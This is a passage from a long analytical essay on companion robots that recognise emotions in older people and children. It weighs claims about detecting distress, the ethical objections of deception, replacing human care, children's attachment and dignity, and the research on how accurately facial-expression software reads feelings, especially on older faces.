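This argument works only if the robot catches real distress without raising too many false alarms. Suppose it checks a resident 100 times, she is distressed five of those times, and it is right 90% of the time whether she is distressed or not. On average it will catch 4.5 of the five and raise 9.5 false alarms, so about two alerts in three will be wrong. That might be tolerable if the robot only asks a gentle question, as An'an did. If each alert summons a nurse, the staff will soon learn to ignore them.

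A correct alert also helps only if someone has time to act on it. Broadbent and colleagues found that family doctors could not go through detailed daily reports from dozens of ElliQ users, so the team designed a weekly summary. A week is a long time for a person's distress to go unnoticed. The shortage of carers makes the robot attractive, but it also limits what the robot can achieve by detecting distress.

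### Confiding in something that cannot judge

In Discover's *The Turkle Test*, Breazeal said that people might tell a robot things they would keep from a doctor "for fear of sounding like a 'bad' patient". For example, someone who has skipped her pills has no reason to fear a robot's disapproval. Breazeal and colleagues cite a study in which people interviewed about cutting down on alcohol were more willing to share sensitive information with a conversational program than with a human counsellor. They also quote an older person who told Jibo that life in assisted living was "pretty lousy" and advised it to stay young.

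The students who talked to Blossom, the soft robot described earlier, rated their comfort in sharing emotions with it at 6.09 out of 7. But Fu and colleagues gave them easy subjects, things they were grateful for and achievements they were proud of, and did not compare the robot with a human listener. Results from eleven students are also weak evidence of how a frightened 85-year-old would behave.

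People can confide in a diary, so confiding does not require emotion recognition. It supports the case for a robot only if people tell the robot things they would otherwise keep to themselves, and are better off for it. If a lonely man tells his robot about his grief and so stops telling his daughter, he may have lost something.

This argument also conflicts with the previous one. A robot that notices distress is most useful if it alerts a carer, but a person who knows it might do this has a reason to be guarded. For example, ElliQ's terms of service include consent to share data with partner organisations, and some programmes produce reports that users can share with their doctors. Designers could let users choose what the robot passes on, though a person with dementia may not remember choosing.

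### When the alternative is an empty room

All four arguments look stronger if the user would otherwise have nobody. Murali Doraiswamy, a psychiatrist at Duke University, says in *Could AI-powered Robot “Companions” Combat Human Loneliness?* (Duke University, 2023) that the evidence favours a real friend as the best solution. But he argues that until society gives more priority to social ties and care, robots can serve the many isolated people "who have no other solutions". On this view, it is unfair to compare a robot with an attentive daughter or nurse whom the person does not have.

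The lives of two users fit the argument. Elicati became very depressed after losing her husband of 65 years, and wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. Ross Argabrite, a 76-year-old on round-the-clock oxygen, told CPR News that he spent much of his time alone on his couch. He enjoyed Ryan's corny jokes.

Sermo, a network for doctors, surveyed 307 care providers in Europe and the United States, and 69% of the physicians thought that social robots could keep patients company, make them less isolated and perhaps benefit their mental health. Doraiswamy and Broadbent, who cite the survey, have both advised Sermo and technology companies.

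The comparison with an empty room works only for people who really would be alone, and many have other options. New York's Office for the Aging also runs programmes at senior centres. In south-west England, an Age UK charity is trying out on-screen AI companions to supplement the waiting list for human befrienders. A fair test would compare an emotion-aware robot with these options, or with a cheaper robot that doesn't recognise emotions. It would also count the harm from the robot's mistakes, such as responding to grief with a cheerful remark, because a person left alone would not be exposed to them. The comparison also stops being valid if relatives visit less because the person now has a robot for company, since the robot is then partly causing the loneliness used to justify it.

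Young children are rarely alone in this sense, because the usual alternative to a talking toy is a parent, another child or an ordinary teddy bear. Children growing up apart from one or both parents can be an exception. UBTECH, the maker of Wukong, plans to donate 100 humanoids in 2026 as part of a programme for groups that include these children and older people living alone. The robots would have faces and voices that recreate particular people.

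### What makers and buyers claim

UBTECH (2026) also makes the boldest claim about recognition, that its U1 humanoids can recognise more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. Its announcement does not describe a test, and without one the figure is hard to interpret. If the people in the test were calm nine-tenths of the time, software that always answered "calm" would be 90% accurate. If the test contained 20 feelings in equal numbers, guessing would score 5%, so 90% would be remarkable.

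The Chinese newspaper 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), in *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), repeats UBTECH's figure. It also reports that the Guangxi region bought 35 Fubao KZ100 robots for welfare homes and community care centres, to give older people psychological support and daily company. According to the newspaper, the robot recognises anxiety, helps to calm it and relieves loneliness, but the article does not explain how the robot detects anxiety or how often it is right. Cong Dachao, who directs home-robot strategy at Haier, an appliance maker with its own companion robot, says in the article that understanding emotions is one of such robots' core weaknesses.

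Makers also point to sales. Navel Robotics, a Munich company, says 100 of its robots are in daily use in care homes, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. Orders show that care homes find the idea persuasive, but they are weaker evidence of benefit than an improvement in residents would be.

New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users of the ElliQ robot. Broadbent and colleagues say the figure came from 107 older adults who had lived with the robot for at least 30 days. They give no loneliness scores from before and after, so it probably means that 95% of these users said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up within a month. By September 2023 the state had delivered more than 300 of its 834 robots, so the 107 were probably a minority of those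 who had received one.

A wider survey, which overlaps with New York's, covered programmes in the United States and Canada. Of 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those (about 138 people) agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The share among all 278 would be 50% if everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, and 87% if they would all have agreed. The lower half of that range deserves more weight, because the people who replied had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't.

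ElliQ asked users the survey questions itself. Many people in earlier tests had come to see it as a friend, so users may have found it awkward to say that its company had made no difference. Broadbent and colleagues did not compare the answers with those given to a human interviewer, so they cannot show whether people were franker with the robot, as supporters could argue.

There was no control group either. Someone like Elicati might have felt less lonely after some months anyway as her grief eased. ElliQ also plays music, sets up video calls and gives reminders, so even a real drop in loneliness would not show that responding to feelings had caused it. Broadbent and colleagues, who include company staff, call for randomised trials. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports mixed results from studies of other companion robots. In October 2026, UTMB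 (2026), a Texas medical school, was still recruiting older people for a study of ElliQ.

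## The case that a robot's sympathy deceives and demeans

The robots' moral critics would object even if every ElliQ user who reported feeling less lonely really was less lonely, because they do not think that feeling better is the same as being better off. *In the hands of machines* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, gave this objection its classic form years before ElliQ or Pepper existed. The Sparrows argue that robots comfort people by deceiving them, and that robots will take the place of human company. Other critics worry about children's attachments and about treating adults like children. These objections need separate answers, because even a robot that deceived no one could replace a person's only visitor.

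### Comfort that rests on a false belief

The deception argument has five steps:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone.
2. People who feel cared for by a robot hold a false belief about it, consciously or unconsciously, and their comfort comes from that belief.
3. People want to be cared for, not merely to believe that someone cares.
4. A robot that comforts people through a false belief therefore does not improve their lives, and can harm them.
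5. Anyone who sets out to create such a belief, even out of kindness, is manipulating a person.

The Sparrows argue that caring for someone requires sharing their frailty. Sometimes the only fitting response to a friend's suffering is to cry, and the tears mean something because the person crying can suffer too. The Sparrows accept that their objection would no longer apply if robots ever had real feelings, but they think this highly unlikely.

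The claim about what people want draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users a convincing illusion of a better life. The Sparrows think most people would refuse to swap their real lives for it. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) likewise focuses on the objective elements of welfare rather than on happiness. But Nozick's machine replaces a whole life, and someone who would refuse it can still enjoy two hours of illusion at the cinema. The thought experiment therefore counts mainly against a robot that becomes most of a person's social life.

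The claim that the comfort depends on a false belief is easier to attack. In a footnote, the Sparrows concede that people might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but no substitute for human contact. Writing in 2006, they could add that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. But Anthony Niemiec, the widower described earlier, has kept his ElliQ for years while knowing that it is a machine. His case doesn't show how common this is, and ElliQ is useful in other ways, but people can enjoy a robot for years without being fooled by it.

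The Sparrows could reply that Niemiec's delusion is unconscious. People do respond to a friendly voice before they think about where it comes from. But if anyone who takes comfort from a robot counts as deluded, whatever she says she believes, then no evidence could count against the argument. By the same reasoning, anyone who cries over a character in a novel would also be deluded.

Emotion recognition makes the charge of deception more serious. When the robot Ryan responds to a negative score with "I'm sorry to hear that!", it may have detected the sadness correctly, but it feels no sorrow. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) describe recognising a child's expression as an especially compelling way to create the illusion that a robot has a mind. Reducing misreadings therefore strengthens the illusion even as it makes the robot more useful.

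### Pretence and deceit

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, distinguish harmless pretence from harmful deceit. They consider it harmless pretence when a puppeteer makes small children think that puppets have minds. They argue that such an illusion becomes harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what a robot can do. For example, a father may believe that a robot toy will notice if his four-year-old daughter is upset, even though she knows it is only a toy.

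Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, points out that the charge of deception combines several complaints: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are not real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. Since a robot has no intentions, any blame for intending to deceive falls on the people who design it, sell it or give it to someone. People also show emotions they do not feel. A nurse at the end of a long shift may act more cheerful than she feels, and few patients would call her a fraud. The Sparrows could answer that the nurse is capable of caring, so a patient who trusts her is not wrong about what she is.

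John Danaher, another philosopher, analysed the Sparrows' vision of robot-run care for the website of IEET, a think tank. In other work he distinguishes robots that seem to have feelings they lack from robots that conceal abilities they have, and he considers the concealment worse. By that standard, a talking companion that secretly reports a user's mood to staff is more objectionable than one that claims to be sorry. Clear-headedness like Niemiec's would not protect users, because they can know that a robot is a machine without knowing what it reports.

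### Settling for the appearance

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, objects to companion robots even when they fool no one. She describes children who looked at a live but motionless Galapagos turtle and saw no need for it to be alive. Her own small daughter, who had grown up with simulated fish tanks, spotted a jellyfish in the Mediterranean and exclaimed that it looked "so realistic". Turkle finds the children's attitude unsettling. She fears that people who know a companion robot is a machine will still accept the appearance of being understood and stop expecting the real thing, so reminding them that it is a machine would not help.

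Her opponents can reply that people have long confided in dogs and diaries without expecting less of their friends. Anecdotes cannot show whether robots are different, because that depends on how people change over years. Children's remarks about robots are also mixed. *A sequential explanatory mixed-methods study on the acceptance of a social robot* (2026) quotes Chinese primary-school pupils who practised English with a robot called Lvbao. One said, "When it nods, I feel it understands me." Another said that Lvbao's failures to understand were a reminder that it was "just a robot".

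A robot's mistakes may remind children that they are talking to a machine, but not always. Sharkey and Sharkey recount a study in which Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children, aged 5 to 13, to two MIT robots, Cog and Kismet. When Kismet did not answer, children said it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. Their view of the robots hardly changed even after the researchers showed them how the machines worked.

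### Robots in place of people

A care home can use a robot to give residents more help with the same staff, or to look after the same residents with fewer staff. Sparrow and Sparrow have few objections when staffing stays the same, but they expect managers to cut it. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australia's high-care homes at the time. The people who wash and feed a frail resident, or clean her room, may also be the only people she talks to, so the Sparrows oppose even cleaning robots that would reduce that contact.

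This argument is in some tension with the Sparrows' own doubt that robots will save money. Care workers earn so little, they argue, that a robot would have to be extremely cheap to compete. If they are right, managers would have little financial reason to replace anyone. The danger of replacement grows as robots get cheaper, and ElliQ's monthly fee is already far below a carer's wages.

Emotion recognition could also give care-home managers an excuse to have staff check on residents less often. A manager could hardly claim that a robot seal with no such ability was checking on residents. But if a robot is supposed to notice distress, the manager can argue that fewer rounds will do no harm. Residents would then lose human company because of an ability that the robot may not have.

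The best reply is that managers and families choose substitution, and that staffing rules could prevent it. Robots can also bring people together. The Conversation suggests that companion technology should encourage people to phone friends or leave the house, rather than act as an artificial friend. Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata, who filmed care-home residents with PARO, found that residents talked to one another more. Shibata invented PARO, so an independent result would be more persuasive.

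The Sparrows propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question both roboticists and critics before voting. The Sparrows would not limit the choice to a robot or no company, because the real options include more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person. They expect most proposed uses of robots would lose the vote.

Research gives only a rough idea of how such a vote would go. According to The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis*, an overview from McMaster University found that older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person, yet saw a relationship with a humanoid as "counterfeit, a deception". *Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* (2025) reviews 49 studies with 6,670 older participants, and lists ethical discomfort and fear of dependence among their worries. But it selected studies that reported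 fear or other negative reactions, so it can't show how common such reactions are. Bradwell, Jones and colleagues note that few researchers have directly measured how widely people share the philosophers' concerns.

### Attachment in early childhood

The Sharkeys fear that robots could damage young children's attachment, the deep bond between a child and a main carer. Psychologists have found that children form secure attachments to carers who notice their signals and respond promptly and appropriately. A robot can respond promptly, but the Sharkeys doubt that it can respond appropriately, because that depends on why the child is upset. A child crying over a lost toy needs a different response from a child crying because someone has hurt her, even if their faces look the same. Mothers who often misjudge what their babies want, for example by playing with them when they are tired, tend to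 have insecurely attached children. The Sharkeys conclude that a child raised almost entirely by a robot would form an insecure attachment at best.

Their evidence is indirect, because testing this on children would be unethical. They cite Harry Harlow's experiments, in which baby monkeys clung to cloth-covered dummy mothers for comfort but grew up with severe social problems. They limit the claim to near-exclusive care of children up to about five, and write that occasional use may be no worse than a few hours of television.

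The AI researcher Joanna Bryson thought even this was alarmist. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, she predicted that parents would use robots to complement human care, as they already use television, and that manufacturers would undersell their robots' abilities to avoid liability. The prediction about manufacturers has not held for companion robots in general, given UBTECH's claims for its humanoids. Bryson worried instead that some children would come to prefer robots because machines are more predictable than people. If she is right, a more reliable robot could be riskier for those children.

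Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) respond in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* that they chose the extreme case deliberately, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This is a sensible way to look for risks, but it does not show whether twenty minutes a day with a talking toy harms a child, and their argument gives little reason to think it does if the child has attentive adults around.

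### Toys for adults, and three kinds of dignity

Giving a furry robot to an 85-year-old woman with dementia may suggest that she has become a child again. Harry Cayton has made this complaint about doll therapy, in which carers give people with dementia dolls. He argues that the idea of a "second childhood" encourages carers to focus on what people have lost and to take decisions away from them. The woman may have raised children and run a business, and she still has a past and preferences that a child does not.

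Whether a robot demeans older people depends largely on how staff introduce it. Older people in research by Turkle and colleagues felt free to play with robots when the researchers presented this as a valued, grown-up activity. But a robot that looks nothing like a toy can still treat people like children, as Jibo did to the older adults who resented its suggestion of a nap.

Infantilisation is one of several threats to dignity, a word with at least three meanings in this debate. Sparrow and Sparrow use it for the respect that every person deserves as someone with her own aims, which rules out manipulating her even to make her happy. They also stress recognition, which a person receives when another human being gives weight to her wishes. When a cleaner moves a chair because a resident asks, the resident feels that she matters to someone, an experience she would not get from a robot that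 did the same task.

In everyday care, dignity often means freedom from humiliation. A woman told a British parliamentary committee that she had found her husband almost in tears in hospital after he had spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. A machine that brought the bottle at once would have spared him that humiliation, but it would not have given him any recognition. A companion robot that responds to sadness appears to offer recognition, so critics find it more troubling than a robot that fetches things.

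### A seal that is only sometimes a machine

These arguments mostly assume that a person either knows what the robot is or does not, but a person's understanding may change from day to day. A woman with dementia might remind a nurse to charge PARO on Monday, then ask on Tuesday whether it has eaten.

If she is just as calm on Monday, when she doesn't think the seal is alive, then a conscious false belief cannot be what comforts her, and the deception argument loses most of its force even on Tuesday, when she does. If the seal calms her only when she thinks it is alive, the argument applies, but it is less clear that she is worse off. The Sparrows say that people need to know the truth to get what they want from the world. That matters to a man who stops looking for friends because he thinks his robot is one, but on Tuesday the woman may be unable to use the truth, and it may only upset her.

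The nurse still has to answer her question. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) points out that, to limit distress and loss of dignity, human carers already do things that some would call deceptive, and that a robot that fully imitated them would sometimes deceive people too. But a nurse can avoid lying by saying "You take good care of him", which is kind on either day. A talking robot would have to work out what the woman currently believes, and software that estimates her feelings does not do this. If the robot keeps reminding her that it is a machine, as ElliQ does, the reminder would be harmless on Monday but might feel like a bereavement on Tuesday.

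The objection to substitution applies whatever she believes about the seal that day. If the home cuts her nurse's visits from 16 minutes to ten because the seal keeps her quiet, she loses six minutes of human company. The objection to infantilisation also depends little on what she believes. Staff who drop the seal in her lap and talk to her in a baby voice are being disrespectful even on a day when she doesn't notice.

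### Whether a robot has to pretend

If a robot worked just as well without claiming to have feelings, its makers would have little excuse for the pretence. Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning* with 52 fourth-grade pupils, aged nine and ten, at three Chicago schools. They randomly assigned 17 to a robot with a fictional personality, 18 to a factual robot and 17 to no robot. All the pupils continued their usual class lessons in social and emotional skills.

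Each pupil in the robot groups had four one-to-one lessons over two weeks with a Misty robot, which used Google's Gemini model to converse. The lessons taught pupils to resolve disputes by saying what the problem is, thinking of solutions, exploring the outcomes and picking a solution. The fictional robot told stories about problems with its own friends and described its feelings. The factual robot presented the same situations as hypothetical stories about other people, and said that it had no friends or emotions. Both used the same expressive voice and movements.

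Pupils took a nine-point test before and after. The researchers also calculated a normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement the pupil could have made:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (9 − score before)

| Group | Pupils with final tests | Average before | Average after | Average normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional robot | 15 | 5.67 | 7.20 | 0.42 |
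| Factual robot | 17 | 4.65 | 6.88 | 0.56 |
| No robot | 17 | 4.76 | 5.24 | −0.21 |

Both robot groups gained significantly more than the group without a robot. That group's figure is negative even though its average score rose, because the formula gives heavy weight to drops by strong pupils. A fall from 8 to 6 counts as −2, while a rise from 4 to 6 counts as only +0.4. Raw scores are a fairer measure, and they rose by about 1.5 points with the fictional robot, 2.2 with the factual one and 0.5 with no robot.

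Wright and colleagues also report that the two robots produced equivalent gains, to within half a standard deviation, but their published figures do not support this. The difference in normalised gain was 0.14 in favour of the factual robot, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.39. Half a standard deviation is about 0.21, so the interval extends well past the limit. The reported test result instead matches a limit of 0.5 on the gain scale itself, which is about 1.2 standard deviations. The study therefore found no reliable difference in gains between the robots, but it did not show that the gains were equivalent.

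In the later lessons, pupils with the factual robot used the ideas they had been learning more often when they spoke than pupils with the fictional one. An automated grader, which agreed well with human graders on a sample, gave the two groups similar scores in the first two lessons. In the third, the factual robot's pupils scored 0.72 per utterance against 0.49 for the fictional robot's, and in the fourth, 0.79 against 0.47. The factual robot's pupils may have understood the material better, or the fictional robot's stories may have distracted the others. But the later lessons asked pupils to judge solutions, and some may have been too polite to criticise how a robot handled problems it presented as its own. In UChicago News' *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend*, Wright says the fictional feelings may have made pupils less comfortable using the lesson's language.

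The researchers expected pupils to feel closer to the fictional robot than to the factual one, enjoy it more and tell it more about themselves, but they found no difference. The fictional robot may not have deceived pupils much. On a scale from 0 to 3, pupils with the fictional robot rated its feelings at 1.12 on average, or roughly "a little", compared with 0.17 for the factual robot.

The study had fewer pupils than the 111 the team's own calculation called for, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the robots. Two weeks was also too short to rule out a novelty effect. The fictional robot combined personal stories, friends and feelings, so the results can't show which of these mattered. The study also didn't compare a robot with a human tutor or a tablet, so the extra individual attention could explain the gains over ordinary lessons. In *Exploring Socially Assistive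 Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026) compared robots with a tablet alone in a related activity and found no statistical difference in quiz results or in how pupils saw themselves.

Being obviously a machine may even help a robot with some tasks. In *Robotic reading companions can mitigate oral reading anxiety in children*, Wright, Vegesna and colleagues (2025) found that reading aloud to a robot can ease children's anxiety. A companion may be different from a tutor, though, because closeness is much of its purpose. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which children trusted a robot less and felt less close to it after it disclosed that it was a machine.

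The Chicago robots did not adapt to pupils' feelings, but a factual robot could. When Ryan detects sadness, it could replace "I'm sorry to hear that!" with "You seem sad. Would you like to call your daughter?" It would still need to detect the sadness correctly, but it would not have to claim to feel sad itself.

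## Whether robots can tell what older people and children feel

A robot can misread someone because the person's face does not show the feeling, in which case even flawless software would miss it. The software may also misread a face that shows the feeling clearly. Better training photographs can reduce only the second kind of error. A single accuracy figure, such as UBTECH's 90%, does not separate the two.

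### How much a face gives away

Most face-reading software assumes that people scowl when they are angry, pout when they are sad and smile when they are happy. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption across six emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, also titled *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, lists the four conditions the reviewers set. For a scowl to reveal anger, it must appear whenever someone is angry (reliability) and rarely at other times (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies and populations (generalisability), and researchers must show that the scowling person really is angry (validity).

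Reliability was low in the pooled analysis the review draws on, which covered 47 studies with 3,599 people. Researchers recorded faces while something provoked an emotion. The expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional events on average, and in no more than 25% for any single emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Their expressions were moderately reliable and specific for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

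At the average rate of 19%, a robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss about four angry moments in five, however good its camera. Specificity is harder to judge because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. But even a small false-positive rate can make most detections wrong. For example, a care-home resident might be angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 20% of her angry moments and 5% of her other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, she would then scowl in 10 of the 50 angry ones and about 48 of the rest, so only about one scowl in six would mean anger.

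Smiles have the same problem. In one field study, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters gave the full smile, with raised cheeks, that supposedly marks real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone at the time. People smile at each other to be friendly and may well smile at a friendly robot for the same reason.

Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote an earlier reply to Barrett, which points out that researchers have found nearly 200 times that people in very different cultures can match faces to a list of emotion words. Barrett's side answers that much of this agreement comes from providing the list, since people agree far less when they have to supply the word themselves. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett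 versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, makes the fair objection to some tests of this kind that people may not sort a pile of photographs by emotion even if faces and feelings are statistically linked. But all of this evidence is about how people label faces, and a robot's accuracy depends on how often the label matches what the person in front of it feels.

Another reply, from Keltner, Alan Cowen and two colleagues, is that the critics tested too crude a theory. They count more than 20 emotions, which people express with their voices and bodies as well as their faces, and in ways that depend on the situation. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) looked for such patterns in videos. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the researchers trained a network on human ratings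 of 186,744 videos, then used it to label six million more from 144 countries. Similar expressions appeared in similar settings around the world, such as "triumph" at sporting events. SciTechDaily puts the shared portion at about 70%.

This is good evidence that facial expressions vary with the situation, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the network learned from the ratings of people who watched the videos. Pocket's *facial expressions do not reveal emotions* argues that such systems detect movements but not what they mean to the person making them.

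In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues asked people to watch short clips of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes, film their own faces and report what they felt. More than 1,300 people took the survey in English and 61 in Japanese, producing 45,231 reactions to 2,185 clips. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a clip, they could predict the average reported feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. When they used a single viewer's face, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

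Even the lower figures are limited, because they measure how well one person's face predicted what the average viewer felt, not what that person felt. Participants also had instructions to use their faces expressively, and their average age was in the thirties, so there is little reason to expect the same figures for a reserved 85-year-old.

Both camps find that faces carry some information about feelings but that one person's face carries rather little, so they agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Cowen's side gets its impressive results by averaging across people, which removes each person's quirks. A companion robot has only one person to look at, and averaging 30 frames of that person's face, as Ryan does, smooths out blinks but keeps the quirks.

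### Accuracy as agreement with observers

No instrument measures anger or sadness directly. Barrett and colleagues note that heart rate and similar signals do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers rely on what people report or what observers think. They complain that researchers often call agreement between these judgements "accuracy".

AffectNet's labels are also observers' guesses. A network that scores 90% on them agrees with the observers 90% of the time, and it is marked wrong when it correctly identifies an emotion that they misjudged.

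It is possible to estimate how good the guessers are. Shi, Groechel and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions for Children*, had human annotators mark whether autistic children's feelings seemed pleasant or unpleasant in videos of them with a robot tutor. The annotators agreed 81% of the time. If each annotator made mistakes independently, and equally often in both directions, each would have been right about 89% of the time, since two such annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

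0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81

The annotators' true accuracy could be lower than this, because people who share a false belief about faces can agree with each other and still be wrong. Either way, a claim of 90% accuracy for a robot would mean that it matches or outperforms people who watched the same children on video and had only two options to choose from.

### Older faces

With posed photographs, researchers don't have to guess which expression each person was trying to make. The photographs can be used to test whether software reads old faces as well as young ones, but not whether it detects feelings. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five freely available models on FACES, a set of 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. Each person posed with angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad and neutral expressions.

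All five models did worse on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The best fell from 92.0% to 78.2%, and the worst from 61.5% to 46.8%. Human raters found the older faces harder too, and fell from 85% to 76%. But the models did not simply share the human difficulty. They made mistakes of their own, which depended on whether they had learned from AffectNet or from RAF-DB, another collection of internet photographs. The table gives the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points:

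| Expression | Models trained on RAF-DB | Models trained on AffectNet | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −37.3 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −30.5 | −1.3 | −13.1 |
| Anger | −18.7 | +2.2 | −11.4 |
| Neutral | −9.7 | −60.7 | −11.3 |
| Sadness | −1.3 | −10.5 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | −0.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The models trained on AffectNet read 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. Most of the ordinary day is neutral, so this error would do more damage in use than the overall figures suggest. Suppose an older woman's face is at rest 80% of the time and shows each of the five emotions 4% of the time. The best model read 32.5% of older neutral faces correctly and, working back from its average, about 87% of the others. Over her day, its accuracy would be:

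0.80 × 32.5% + 0.20 × 87% ≈ 43%

The same calculation for a young adult gives 94%. The gap would grow from 14 points on the photographs to about 50 in the living room, and the older woman's face would be at rest in roughly six in seven of the cases where the model labelled her "sad" or "angry". The 80% is an assumption, but the result stays bad as long as her face is neutral most of the time.

Ryan's network was also trained on AffectNet. If it has the same bias, it would give a negative score to someone who is just sitting still. Averaging over three seconds would not help much, because the same resting face would tend to get the same wrong score in every frame. This possibility makes it more likely that the network misread the resting face of the 91-year-old man described earlier, who said "I had fun" while his face scored −0.37.

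Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three other networks on AffectNet and found that they also mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, describes a test of four commercial systems whose readings of "anger" and "neutral" were less trustworthy for older people. However, all of these tests used FACES. Gaya-Morey and colleagues looked for other suitable collections and found none with enough older faces. Together, the studies show that many models share the problem, but the evidence still comes from the same 57 older people in a studio.

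Training seems to be the main cause. Wang froze each network and retrained only its final layer, which turns facial features into a label. When trained on young faces, this layer was 11 to 21 points worse on older people than on young ones. When it was trained on photographs of just 36 older people, the gap fell to 4 points or less. The networks had already been extracting the right details from older faces, but the final layer had mislabelled them.

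Gaya-Morey and colleagues tried a different remedy. AffectNet has few older faces, so they made each photograph count for more in training the rarer its combination of age group and expression was:

weight = (photographs in the rarest group) / (photographs in this group)

This raised their best network's average score for older faces from 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed expressions and false alarms. Its score for younger adults' faces stayed at about 0.85.

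Both remedies are cheap, so a maker has little excuse for selling care homes a robot that has had neither. Abdollahi and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted Ryan's network with pictures of people over 50. But Wang trained and tested the new final layers on the same kind of studio photograph, and faces are harder to see in a care home. *Remembering past emotions* points out that glasses, which many older people wear, hide part of the eye region. How a face is framed can matter even more than age. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, two of the models trained on RAF-DB stopped recognising happiness altogether, in young people as well as old.

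### Frowns of concentration

Photographs also leave out what people do with their faces during a conversation. For *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) filmed 35 people aged 70 or over in Germany while each talked to a human and to Navel, the care-home robot. A hidden experimenter chose Navel's replies from a script, and free software called OpenCV labelled the participants' expressions using video from a camera in the room.

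The software often reported "Sad" or "Disgust". The researchers reviewed the videos and saw that these labels tended to appear while someone was trying to understand a question or think of an answer. People lower their brows when they concentrate, and software often classifies a lowered brow as a negative emotion. The researchers concluded that the readings probably showed effort rather than unhappiness.

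The researchers did not ask participants how they had felt at those moments, so concentration is only an inferred explanation for the "Sad" readings. It fits better than a general bias against older faces, like the one Wang measured, because the readings clustered around the questions. Such a bias could also have produced false "Sad" readings, but it would affect a face at rest at any time.

The researchers were less sceptical about smiles. The software reported "Happy" for more than half of the conversation in 14 participants who were talking with the robot and 13 who were talking with the human, and the researchers took this as a sign that people accepted Navel as a partner. But some of those smiles may have been polite, just as a frown can mean something other than displeasure. In the questionnaire, 33 of the 35 participants called the robot friendly, but few wanted its attention and some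 did not find it calming.

The finding is a problem for companion robots because they mostly ask questions. For example, a robot asks a woman how she slept, she frowns while she tries to remember, and the robot records the frown as distress. A designer could reduce the problem by having the robot ignore frowns for a few seconds after each question, but it might then miss someone whom the question really did upset.

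### Dementia and Parkinson's disease

Yamamoto and colleagues admitted only people who scored at least 24 out of 30 on a standard memory and thinking test, and excluded anyone with a dementia diagnosis, so their participants could have told the robot it was wrong. Neither Wang nor Gaya-Morey and colleagues report separate results for people with dementia, so their figures do not show how reliable a robot such as Ryan would be with the people with dementia it is meant for.

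A robot may mistake advancing dementia for sadness. Wang cites research into using expression software to detect early signs of cognitive decline. If that works, the disease itself must change how the software scores a face. A resident's scores could then gradually fall over a year because her dementia has advanced, even though her mood has stayed the same, and a robot comparing her with healthy people of her age would report growing sadness.

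Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face so much that it hardly moves when the person is amused. Software that measures facial activity, as Tega's does, would rate that person as disengaged whatever they were doing. Retraining might stop a network from labelling a still face as sad, but the network still could not detect amusement that the face doesn't show. The disease often makes the voice quieter and flatter too, so the person's words are the best evidence of what they feel.

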